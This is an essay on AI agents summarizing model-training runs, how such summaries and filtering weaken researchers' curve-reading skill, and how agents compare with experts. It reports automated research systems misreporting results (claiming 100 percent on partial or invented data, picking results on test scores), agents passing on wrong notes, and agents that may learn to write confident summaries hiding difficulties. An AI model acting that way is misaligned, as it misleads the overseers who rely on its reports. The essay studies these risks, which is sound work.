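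Forecasting exercises don't depend on rare faults, because a researcher gets feedback from every run, including the healthy ones. She looks at the first fifth of a run, draws how she expects the rest of the curve to look, and then compares her drawing with what happened. The drawing prevents her from persuading herself afterwards that she knew the outcome all along. The runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* would be good material, since the scores the paper uses for language models would also work for people. She should practise on the kind of run she will have to judge, given that a language model trained on thousands of extra pretraining runs became worse at forecasting rewards.

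Public logs are free, and a log from a project similar to the learner's own will probably help her most, as it did the models in that benchmark. But many public logs are too sparse to show much, and people are probably more likely to publish runs that worked. Logs also rarely record what caused a problem. Marin's are unusually valuable because the team wrote down what it suspected, what it tried and what happened next. A learner could pause at each of these steps and make her own diagnosis before reading on.

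That resembles the exercises that Klein's company, ShadowBox Training, uses to teach decision making. Trainees read a difficult scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank the possible actions and explain their ranking, then compare both with those of a panel of experts. An exercise on a training run might stop just after a loss spike and ask learners whether to continue, go back to a checkpoint or collect more measurements, and what the loss should do next if their diagnosis is right.

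This would give researchers practice in deciding what to do, which classifying curves doesn't. But it would reward them for agreeing with experts who may be wrong. When the training run is small, a team can avoid this problem by restarting from the same checkpoint, trying each option and showing researchers the results.

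## What an agent's summary leaves out of a run

Researchers have to look at runs to practise in any of these ways, and in some laboratories agents now do much of this work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes how the company's research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug that model's training run. Codex tracked patterns throughout training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions and proposed fixes.

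The staff received different kinds of output. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model was getting done per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count signs of progress, clarifying questions and the like, ran them over all the session logs and reported its conclusion. A data scientist with odd results from early testing built new charts with the model, which then summarized thousands of data points in under three minutes. Codex also built applications for exploring how the model's behavior differed from that of earlier ones. Researchers using these applications still look at the data, but a reader of the report sees only what the agent counted. OpenAI's account comes from a product announcement and doesn't mention anything that Codex missed.

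Agents can also rerun whole experiments and report the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research, and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A researcher who delegates such work may get back only a verdict and a few numbers.

### Choosing what to keep

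A *run summary* is an agent's written or numerical account of a run, which the researcher reads instead of the curves, logs and transcripts. The agent must choose what to include before anyone knows what will matter. The largest K2-Horizon model trained for 450,000 steps. Logging five quantities at each step would produce 2.25 million numbers, and a summary with 20 of them would keep fewer than one in 100,000.

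A loss curve also leaves out a lot. When a run of 450,000 steps is plotted 1,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels represents 450 steps. But the plot shows the whole run in order, so a reader can see a change that nobody thought to look for.

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four sets of eleven points to show how much a few statistics can leave out. In every set, the average of x is 9, the average of y is 7.5, the correlation is 0.82, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. Plots of the four look nothing alike. One shows an ordinary noisy trend, and another shows a smooth arch. In the third, all the points but one lie on a straight line. In the last, ten points share the same x, and one distant point determines the slope.

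The same can happen with training runs. In this invented example, a researcher tests a change to a model's design by training for 100,000 steps with and without it.

| Step | Loss without the change | Loss with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.80 | 10.80 |
| 20,000 | 2.90 | 2.79 |
| 60,000 | 2.60 | 2.48 |
| 65,000 | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| 100,000 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

Both runs start at a loss of 10.80, finish without a crash and end at 2.40, the lowest loss of each. An agent that reports those facts will reasonably conclude that the change made no difference. But the curves show that the changed model's loss was 0.12 lower until it spiked soon after step 60,000, and the model never regained its lead. A researcher who saw that would want to go back to the checkpoint before the spike, because the change may be a real improvement that the spike concealed.

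The agent could add the number of spikes to its summaries. That would reveal this problem, but not the regular ripples caused by badly shuffled data, or other faults that appear later.

### Failed trials and selected results

An automated system often tries many things and reports the best. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes 20 trials of such a system trying to improve a program that classifies detector signals. The validation score rose from 0.7747 to 0.7827, which a one-line summary could truthfully describe as an improvement. The full record shows that only nine of the 20 proposals led to a valid run, because the other eleven were impossible or changed nothing. It also shows that five runs of the baseline program with different random seeds averaged 0.785, so chance alone could explain the gain.

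Wong's system records every trial. For comparison, Wong also ran a version on two tasks that logged only successful trials, and it left no record of 43 of its 50 trials. On one task all 30 trials failed, so the log was empty, as if nobody had run anything. This isn't a typical loss, because that version dropped failures by design and Wong chose the tasks to cover different failure rates. But an agent that reads such a log afterwards can't report the missing failures, however capable it is.

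*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, decide which experiment to report. Both systems take a research task, run experiments and write a paper. The researchers gave each system sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score.

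Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the top-ranked experiment 82 percent of the time and never picked the bottom one. After it, the system picked the top one 31.5 percent of the time and the bottom one 49 percent. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. Test data no longer provide an independent final check once a system uses them to choose a winner.

If an agent tests five equally good models, each with a standard error of 2.8 points and independent errors, the best of the five scores will be about 3.3 points too high on average. A reader who sees only the best score can't correct for this without knowing that the agent tested four other models.

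In a separate test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the test data, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs. In five runs, including those three, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers didn't always mention this. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels could easily have taken the 100 percent scores for its best results.

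### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much worse an auditor is at detecting faults when it reads only the finished paper. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 automated research projects, half of which had the fault. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged twice whether each project had the fault, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. The table shows how often it was right. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

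| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor's d′ rose from 0.07, which is close to guessing, to 1.3. Even with access to everything, it still raised false alarms on 30 percent of the sound projects.

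The size of the improvement depends partly on how the researchers built the test. The systems rarely or never produced some of the faults, so the researchers planted them by hand. To create leaks, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. The auditor could hardly detect that change from a paper written before it was made. The auditor was a language model from 2025, and people might do better or worse. The comparison still shows that a finished account can leave out the evidence needed to check it.

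### Noticing what nobody asked about

The auditor knew which fault to look for each time, but researchers often find faults they weren't looking for, as when a noisy curve reminded a SmolLM3 engineer of an old bug. An agent asked only whether the loss diverged can answer correctly for every run and still leave out a strange ripple.

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested whether having a specific question makes people less likely to notice something else in their data. They gave students invented data on the body mass index (BMI) of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took in a day. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. Anyone who plotted steps against BMI would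 see a waving gorilla.

The students without hypotheses had 4.8 times the odds of finding the gorilla. Yanai and Lercher describe this as almost five times more likely, but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood. If 25 percent of the students with hypotheses had found it, for example, 62 percent of the others would have, which is about two and a half times the share. The study also had only 33 students (P = 0.034), so the true effect could be much smaller.

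The students with hypotheses often didn't draw the plot at all, because they could answer the questions without it. A researcher who reads a summary is in much the same position, with an adequate answer to the original question and no reason to look further.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected that nobody can observe anything without hypotheses, which they consider the main source of discoveries. Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied that it often helps to analyse a rich dataset with an open mind, whether instead of testing a specific hypothesis or alongside it. Both are partly right about training runs. As Felin and colleagues would argue, a researcher notices an odd ripple because she has expectations about healthy curves. But she has far more expectations than she could list in a request to an agent, and looking at a curve lets her check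 many of them at once.

An agent can draw a plot without mentioning what it shows. In *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset*, a practitioner gave the same data to an OpenAI data-analysis tool. One of the tool's many charts showed the gorilla, but the tool didn't mention it and instead reported a highly significant difference in BMI between men and women. The practitioner admits to some cherry-picking, and newer models may do better.

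### Recovering a senior researcher's correction

A reader with the full record still has to find what matters in it. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this with 26 research projects that agents had run for weeks or months. Senior researchers reviewed the projects several times a day and stepped in when an agent was heading the wrong way. Sun and colleagues built 248 cases from the project histories, each pairing the agent's original plan with one based on the senior researcher's correction.

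Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who were new to the projects read the record from before the correction and chose between the two plans, with an agent available to explain the material. They chose the corrected plan in 182 cases, or 73.4 percent. Guessing would be right half the time, so if they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 47 percent of cases. They had an easier task than the senior researchers, who had to notice for themselves that something was wrong.

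These cases aren't typical research decisions, because Sun and colleagues kept those on which language models' answers varied. They also counted the senior researcher's correction as the right answer. They didn't test people who read only a summary, so the result doesn't show how much the full record helped.

In one case, a small language model scored zero on all 480 attempts at a set of programming questions. According to a note in the project record, earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the evaluation, so the agent planned to try a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one, and a later audit found that the scoring program had graded the raw text without first extracting the answers. When the same outputs were regraded, 70 were correct. An experienced reader who saw all zeros would normally suspect the grading, but the note gave readers a reason not to check it.

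Language models often repeated the original agents' mistakes. Five of them averaged 39.2 percent with the project record and 55.8 percent when they saw only the two plans. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of any model with the record, 63.5 percent. Sun and colleagues point out that the record also contained the original agents' explanations, including the wrong ones. In the programming case, Claude Opus 5 accepted the note's claim. When asked to reconsider, it questioned the scoring and switched to the corrected plan, but it switched back when asked again. An agent that summarizes a run from another agent's notes could pass on an error in the same way, even when the raw outputs would have exposed it.

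### What agents can see that people can't

People never viewed every run themselves. A researcher with dozens of jobs can only skim the curves, and nobody could have read all 21,730 transcripts that Kapoor and colleagues collected. An agent can read every log, apply the same checks to each and draw a plot on request. Even a mediocre summary is probably better than having nobody look at a run.

However, a researcher will request a plot only if she suspects something. In the invented example above, the summary lists two equal losses, so she has no reason to ask for the curves.

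She could ask the agent to look at the plots and report anything strange, but it may miss a trend that contradicts its expectations. Altman and Couch (2026) discuss an earlier test of theirs in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*. They had secretly altered a well-known dataset on diamonds so that larger stones cost less, then asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 to plot it. None of the models ever reported the falling trend, and they instead described the rising one they expected. To find out whether the models were bad at reading plots, the researchers next tried plots with generic labels, and the models described 85 to 100 percent of them correctly.

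The models could apparently detect the falling trend in the diamond data too. In one test, a second copy of the model described the plot fairly accurately without using the labels, but the main model usually doubted or ignored its descriptions. Asking the model to describe the plot before interpreting it raised accuracy to 92 percent on invented data about familiar subjects, such as study time and test scores, but didn't help with the altered datasets. These plots were designed to mislead, and newer models now exist. Still, the training runs that researchers most need to hear about are those that depart from expectations.

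A simple precaution is to attach the same few plots to every summary, whether or not the agent would have selected them, along with a list of every run it started, including the ones that crashed. A researcher who spent ten seconds on each run could look at the loss curves of 100 runs in about 17 minutes. She wouldn't have to know beforehand what to look for, and she would stay in practice at reading the curves.

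## What happens to the reader's skill when agents do the viewing

A researcher who reads only summaries gets little practice at reading curves. If that practice matters, agents could leave laboratories with few people who can tell when a summary is wrong. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers build and keep the skill by viewing many runs and learning how they ended.
2. Agents' summaries replace that viewing.
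3. Nothing else supplies the same practice.

If all three are true, experienced readers will lose the skill and newcomers will never gain it. Losing a skill through lack of use is called *deskilling*, and failing to acquire it because a machine does the work that would have taught it is called *never-skilling*. *AI In Dental Education* uses "never-skilling" for students who finish their training without becoming able to work independently of AI. An experienced researcher who has already acquired the skill could still lose it, so deskilling and never-skilling each need their own evidence.

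People clearly need practice with feedback to build a visual skill. It is less certain how much practice they need to keep it, and someone who has read curves for ten years may stay good at it for a long time with little practice. Researchers also get imperfect practice now, because they get no feedback on the runs they stop.

Summaries replace viewing only if researchers stop opening the plots, and researchers have time to keep opening them. Looking at 2,200 loss curves a year for ten seconds each takes about six hours. But people tend to use help when they have it. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) let eight radiology residents decide whether to consult an AI system while scoring chest X-rays, and the residents consulted it in 70 percent of cases. The residents still had the X-ray in front of them, while a researcher with a run summary may never see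 the curve, so studies of medical AI could underestimate how much summaries affect skill.

A laboratory could also provide the practice in other ways, such as exercises on runs with planted faults. The third premise is therefore true only as long as nobody sets aside time for these exercises.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video.

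*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. Once introduced, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

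The patients had changed too, which makes the fall in the detection rate hard to interpret. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centre with the highest rate at the start, 39.7 percent, also had the largest fall, as one would expect if its earlier rate was partly luck.

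When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which such tools added about 8 percentage points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 36 percent. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had got worse by more than the tool could make up for.

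Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did almost as many examinations without AI in the second period as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that using AI regularly made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who also thought overreliance was part of the cause. If so, the doctors may have kept their skill but used it less carefully, which should be easier to reverse than lost skill would be.

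The closest thing to a replication found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre over three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. To follow their performance over time, the researchers used a cumulative sum, which in its simplest form is

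S = Σ (xᵢ − p)

where x is 1 if the doctor found an adenoma in that patient and 0 if not, and p is the expected rate. The sum climbs while doctors beat the expected rate and falls if they drop below it. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 percent before AI arrived continued to improve in examinations without it. The others neither improved nor declined without it.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team. Doctors in both countries continued to do about half of their examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens when unaided practice stops, which may be a more realistic case. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 American doctors, about three quarters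 of whom used AI in more than 80 percent of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies. A quarter worried about relying on it too much.

A detection rate can also hide a change in what doctors find. A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas in the group examined without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study didn't assign patients at random, so the groups may also have differed in how many cancers they had to begin with. If the letter is right, an agent that reports every small loss spike could similarly distract a researcher from a slow drift.

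### Trainees who learn with AI advice

Trainees often do better while AI is helping them. In Savardi and colleagues' study, agreement among residents rose from 0.67 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when the AI's scores were always shown. Their errors also fell, and they resisted the AI's larger mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes an experiment with brain scans in which trainees reached the right diagnosis 55 percent of the time with AI and 30 percent without it.

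Neither result shows what the trainees could do once the AI was gone. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is taken away. To find out, researchers have to train some people with AI and others without it, then test everyone without it.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) tested how well two groups of dental students, 79 in total, judged the depth of tooth decay on X-rays. Both groups first spent an hour with a teacher and the same 20 X-rays, but one group also saw a copy of each X-ray on which AI had marked the suspected decay in colour. The next day, both groups judged new X-rays without AI. The table shows each group's average score out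 of 60.

| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 30.0 | 27.7 |
| Without AI | 28.8 | 27.4 |

The AI made no significant difference, but neither group improved, so this is a weak test of whether AI helps or hinders learning. Twenty images is also well short of the 50 to 200 cases over which people seem to make much of their early progress.

Two studies described in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* suggest that the amount of practice matters. Medical students who trained with AI on 100 hip X-rays got significantly better at finding fractures, especially those who started with low scores. In the other study, students practiced on only 15 chest X-rays, and those who used AI did no better than those who didn't. But finding a fracture is also simpler than looking for several kinds of abnormality, and the AI was less accurate on the chest X-rays.

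In a small trial reported by *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, residents who learned to classify ultrasound images with AI scored almost as well as those who learned with an expert. Among the twelve residents, those who studied alone averaged 38, those who used AI averaged 52, and those who worked with an expert averaged 54. With so few people in each group, the result needs repeating. An earlier study, *Learning from the machine*, concluded that AI wasn't an effective learning tool. It split eight residents into two groups that read the same 200 chest X-rays, and gave only one group AI as a second reader.

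*Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* pooled 12 randomized trials in clinical training. AI-assisted teaching worked better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures. The two did not differ significantly for assessment and diagnosis, and reading a training run is closer to diagnosis than to performing a procedure.

These experiments don't show never-skilling in image reading, and a few suggest that AI can help people learn. But the trainees still looked at the images themselves. The risk is probably greater when a machine does the whole task, as in some kinds of programming. *Anthropic Study* (2026), a blog post, summarizes a randomized trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17 percent lower on a comprehension test than those without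 one. Engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored at least 65 percent, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent.

The engineers chose how to use the AI, so the weaker ones may have been more likely to delegate. Still, the pattern suggests that newcomers to machine learning should look at a strange curve and diagnose it themselves before asking an agent to explain it.

### A year of filtered runs

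An agent could check every run and still pass the suspicious ones on to the researcher. The researcher in the earlier estimate looks at 2,200 runs a year. If an agent passed on 5 percent of them, she would see 110.

Suppose that 5 percent of all runs have some kind of fault and that the agent finds 80 percent of the faulty ones, which may be optimistic. Her year then looks like this:

| | Faulty | Healthy | Total |
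|---|---|---|---|
| Runs she sees | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| Runs she doesn't see | 22 | 2,068 | 2,090 |
| All runs | 110 | 2,090 | 2,200 |

This could be an efficient way to learn what faults look like. A fault that affects 2 percent of runs would occur 44 times a year, and the agent would show her about 35 of these cases. Because of the prevalence effect, she would overlook a smaller share of the cases she saw. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, she would notice about 31 cases by viewing every run and 33 by viewing only the twentieth of runs that the agent passed on.

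But she would see 22 healthy runs instead of 2,090, and the agent would have picked those 22 because they looked strange. That matters because, in mammography, experience seems mainly to reduce false alarms.

Suppose that 40 percent of faulty runs and 10 percent of healthy ones have ripples in the loss. Among all 2,200 runs, 44 faulty and 209 healthy ones have ripples, so a run with ripples has a 17 percent chance of being faulty. Among the 110 runs that the agent passes on, that chance rises to about 94 percent, even if the agent ignores ripples when it chooses, because about 35 faulty and 2 healthy runs have them.

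Both figures are correct for their own set of runs. But if she has learned from filtered runs, she may misread a run that the agent hasn't selected, such as a new experiment of her own. She may treat a usually harmless ripple as near proof of a fault and stop a healthy run.

She would also never see the 22 faulty runs that the agent missed. Four in five of its alarms would be correct, so it would look reliable, and she would have no way to learn what kinds of fault it overlooks.

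It would help with both problems if she also looked at a random sample of 110 of the 2,090 runs that the agent hadn't passed on. Nearly all would be healthy, but there would be about a 70 percent chance that the sample included at least one fault the agent had missed. Recording how each run ended would let her check her judgments. Nobody knows whether seeing a hundred or so healthy runs a year would be enough to keep a good sense of what is normal.

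### The case that agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think the problem goes well beyond lack of practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that as a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, yet still has to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues build on this point, arguing that agents make the problem worse because they produce more text than people can check and often ask for approval. People get tired and start approving things without examining them. Experienced programmers, for instance, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

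Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't measure it. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to read, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that leave out the difficulties. Those summaries would make problems even harder to notice. This could happen without any developer intending it.

The paper also quotes developers about working with coding agents. One complains that the process has become "stultifying", and another describes having to "babysit the outputs". These complaints are good evidence of boredom, which could well make people less careful, but they don't show that the developers have become worse at finding faults. They also concern code, not training curves.

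One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. This is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people still need the skill to judge an explanation, and that a wrong one can mislead them.

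The colonoscopy results also count against a general claim that overseeing AI weakens people's skills. Experienced doctors in Japan kept or improved their detection rates while using AI for half of their work. The claim is more plausible for researchers who rarely read training diagnostics themselves.

Several of the proposed remedies would be easy to try with training runs. A researcher could write down her verdict on a curve before opening the agent's summary, which would give her practice and keep the summary from influencing her first impression. She could regularly monitor a few runs without an agent. A team could check some summaries against the original logs, or add a summary with a known error to the day's reports to see whether anyone notices.

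Planted errors are better for practice than for measuring someone's skill. Suppose the share a researcher catches falls from 80 percent to 60 percent. If the team plants ten a year, she still has about a one-in-six chance of catching eight or more, so the team could easily miss her decline. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff performance.

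### Measuring the effect on curve reading

No study seems to have measured whether researchers get worse at reading training curves after they hand monitoring to agents, or whether newcomers who start with agents fail to learn the skill. OpenAI's account of Codex shows that agents now monitor important runs, but it doesn't say how much staff still look at the curves or how well they read them.

A laboratory could measure the effect on skill by randomly assigning researchers to read either summaries alone or summaries with curves for six months. At the start and end, everyone would judge unfamiliar runs without an agent. Both tests would need the same mix of normal and abnormal runs, because error rates depend on it. Waite and colleagues report that radiologists make errors on about 33 percent of abnormal images but only about 4 percent of the images in ordinary practice, most of which are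 normal. A researcher who switched to runs that an agent had filtered for problems could therefore make more errors per run without having lost any skill.

Suppose one group catches 80 percent of faults and the other catches 70 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, each group would need to make about 290 judgments of faulty runs. That is 29 faulty runs for each of ten researchers, or more if the researchers differ a lot in skill. Few laboratories could spare 20 people for this, but several could pool their results. Newcomers would need a separate trial, since they have no skill to lose.

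The test could also separate lost skill from carelessness, which the Polish study couldn't do. The researchers would be told before half of the final runs that no agent had checked those runs. If those who had read only summaries did as well as the others on these runs but worse on the rest, they would still have the skill but be relying on the agent to catch the faults.

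## Whether agents judge runs as well as experienced researchers

Losing the skill would matter much less if agents already judged experiments better than experienced researchers do. The best evidence that they might comes from a benchmark in which language models and experts worked on the same research problems with equal computing time.

### Models against 24 experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define *research taste* as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They gave everyone fixed problems, so they measured only design and interpretation. They keep the eight tasks secret to prevent models from training on them, but they published a similar, unused task. In that task, the participant selects 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the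 selection to get the lowest possible loss on new text.

Participants did not write code. They described an experiment in words, and a separate agent, the Coder, wrote the program, ran it on one H100 and reported the results. The Coder was Claude Opus 4.8 for all participants, and it had no information about whether a person or a model had sent the request. Each attempt could use up to 40 GPU-hours within 120 hours of elapsed time. Participants saw a validation score for each solution, but a hidden test score decided the result.

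The experts therefore also worked from reports written by an agent, the Coder. These were fuller than a typical run summary because they had to include the data behind every plot. The Coder wasn't allowed to interpret the results or suggest what to try next. Participants could also watch the training and validation curves during an experiment and cancel it. Another agent answered questions about the Coder's progress. All 24 experts used it, asking a median of 28 questions per run. Models used it in 69 percent of their runs and asked a median of 4 questions in those runs.

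The experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, and none was allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compared it with the average of each model's six runs on the task, which favors the experts.

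The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

Both figures are for reaching the same score, the lower of the two final scores. If a model takes 20 GPU-hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. The table also compares final results on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

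| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |

A multiplier of 2.30 means that Opus 5.5 would need about 17 GPU-hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Its final results were only 14 percent better, so most of its advantage was speed. It also cost less, averaging $282 per run compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

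The exact multiplier is uncertain because results often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. The figure is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and then converted the result into a comparison with the experts. They are more confident that the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0).

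The tasks provide unusually good feedback, since scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and adds little noise. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran Claude Opus 5 without the validation data and scores, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had still seen their scores.

Doing well at these tasks may require little curve reading. A participant can compare validation scores and choose the next experiment without looking closely at the loss. The Coder also fixed bugs in its own programs and reran experiments that it hadn't carried out as described, which probably removed many of the faults a researcher would otherwise have had to notice.

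Working through reports didn't seem to hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 when it worked through the Coder and 0.80 when it wrote its own code and read its own logs. This suggests that complete reports and live curves can be enough for this kind of work, although the margin of error is wide. The experts all worked through the Coder, so nobody knows whether they would have done better with direct access.

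In another test, models predicted the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and the results of earlier ones in the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between successive scores earlier in that run. Simply predicting the last score again gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. The best models' average errors were about halfway between these figures. Models can therefore anticipate some results, but Jaffe and Sherburn report no expert predictions for comparison.

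### Karpathy's overnight experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who created nanochat, released a program called autoresearch. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* quotes part of his announcement and explains how the program works. A person writes instructions in a text file. An agent then edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks its score. It keeps or discards the change, then tries another. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha points out that at about twelve experiments an hour, the agent can run about a hundred in a night.

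*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11 percent faster. According to *No Priors Podcast* (2026), a set of notes on an interview with him, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The notes also list things Karpathy had missed. For example, he had forgotten to regularize one group of weights, and his version of QK-Norm lacked a multiplier, so the model spread its attention too widely.

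Karpathy had tuned this code by hand for months. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent found adjustments in one night that he had missed, including some that affected one another. He concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever results can be measured objectively, and that those at major laboratories trust their intuition too much. *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the AI Psychosis* quotes him as saying, "I don't want to be the researcher in the loop looking at results". But he also told his interviewer that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse," and he doesn't expect the same gains where results are harder to measure.

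This is one person's account of his own project, but it seriously challenges confidence in expert judgment, because Karpathy is very experienced and knew the code well. His agent succeeded largely by trying many changes, about 3 percent of which helped. It needed only one number to decide whether to keep a change, so it never had to notice anything strange in a loss curve, and a five-minute run can't show a fault that appears after days of training. An agent that tries 700 changes will also keep some by luck, so the faster training of the larger model is better evidence than the number of changes kept.

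Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good designs and settings that laboratories have used for years. Kahn reports that he called the older methods far weaker because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. That is a good answer about how the agent generates ideas, but it still chooses between them by comparing scores.

Anthropic has reported a similar result in alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is also a well-specified problem.

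### Models that adjust a live run

An agent monitoring one long run has to decide whether to intervene before it knows the final score. Researchers have begun to test how well language models do this, so far on small runs with faults added on purpose.

*Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) describes software that lets a person or an agent change a run's settings without stopping it. A server passes each command, such as a new learning rate, to the training program, which applies it after the next step. In one test, a human expert watched the curves while fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and lowered the learning rate when the loss began to oscillate. This run reached a lower validation loss than one with a fixed schedule.

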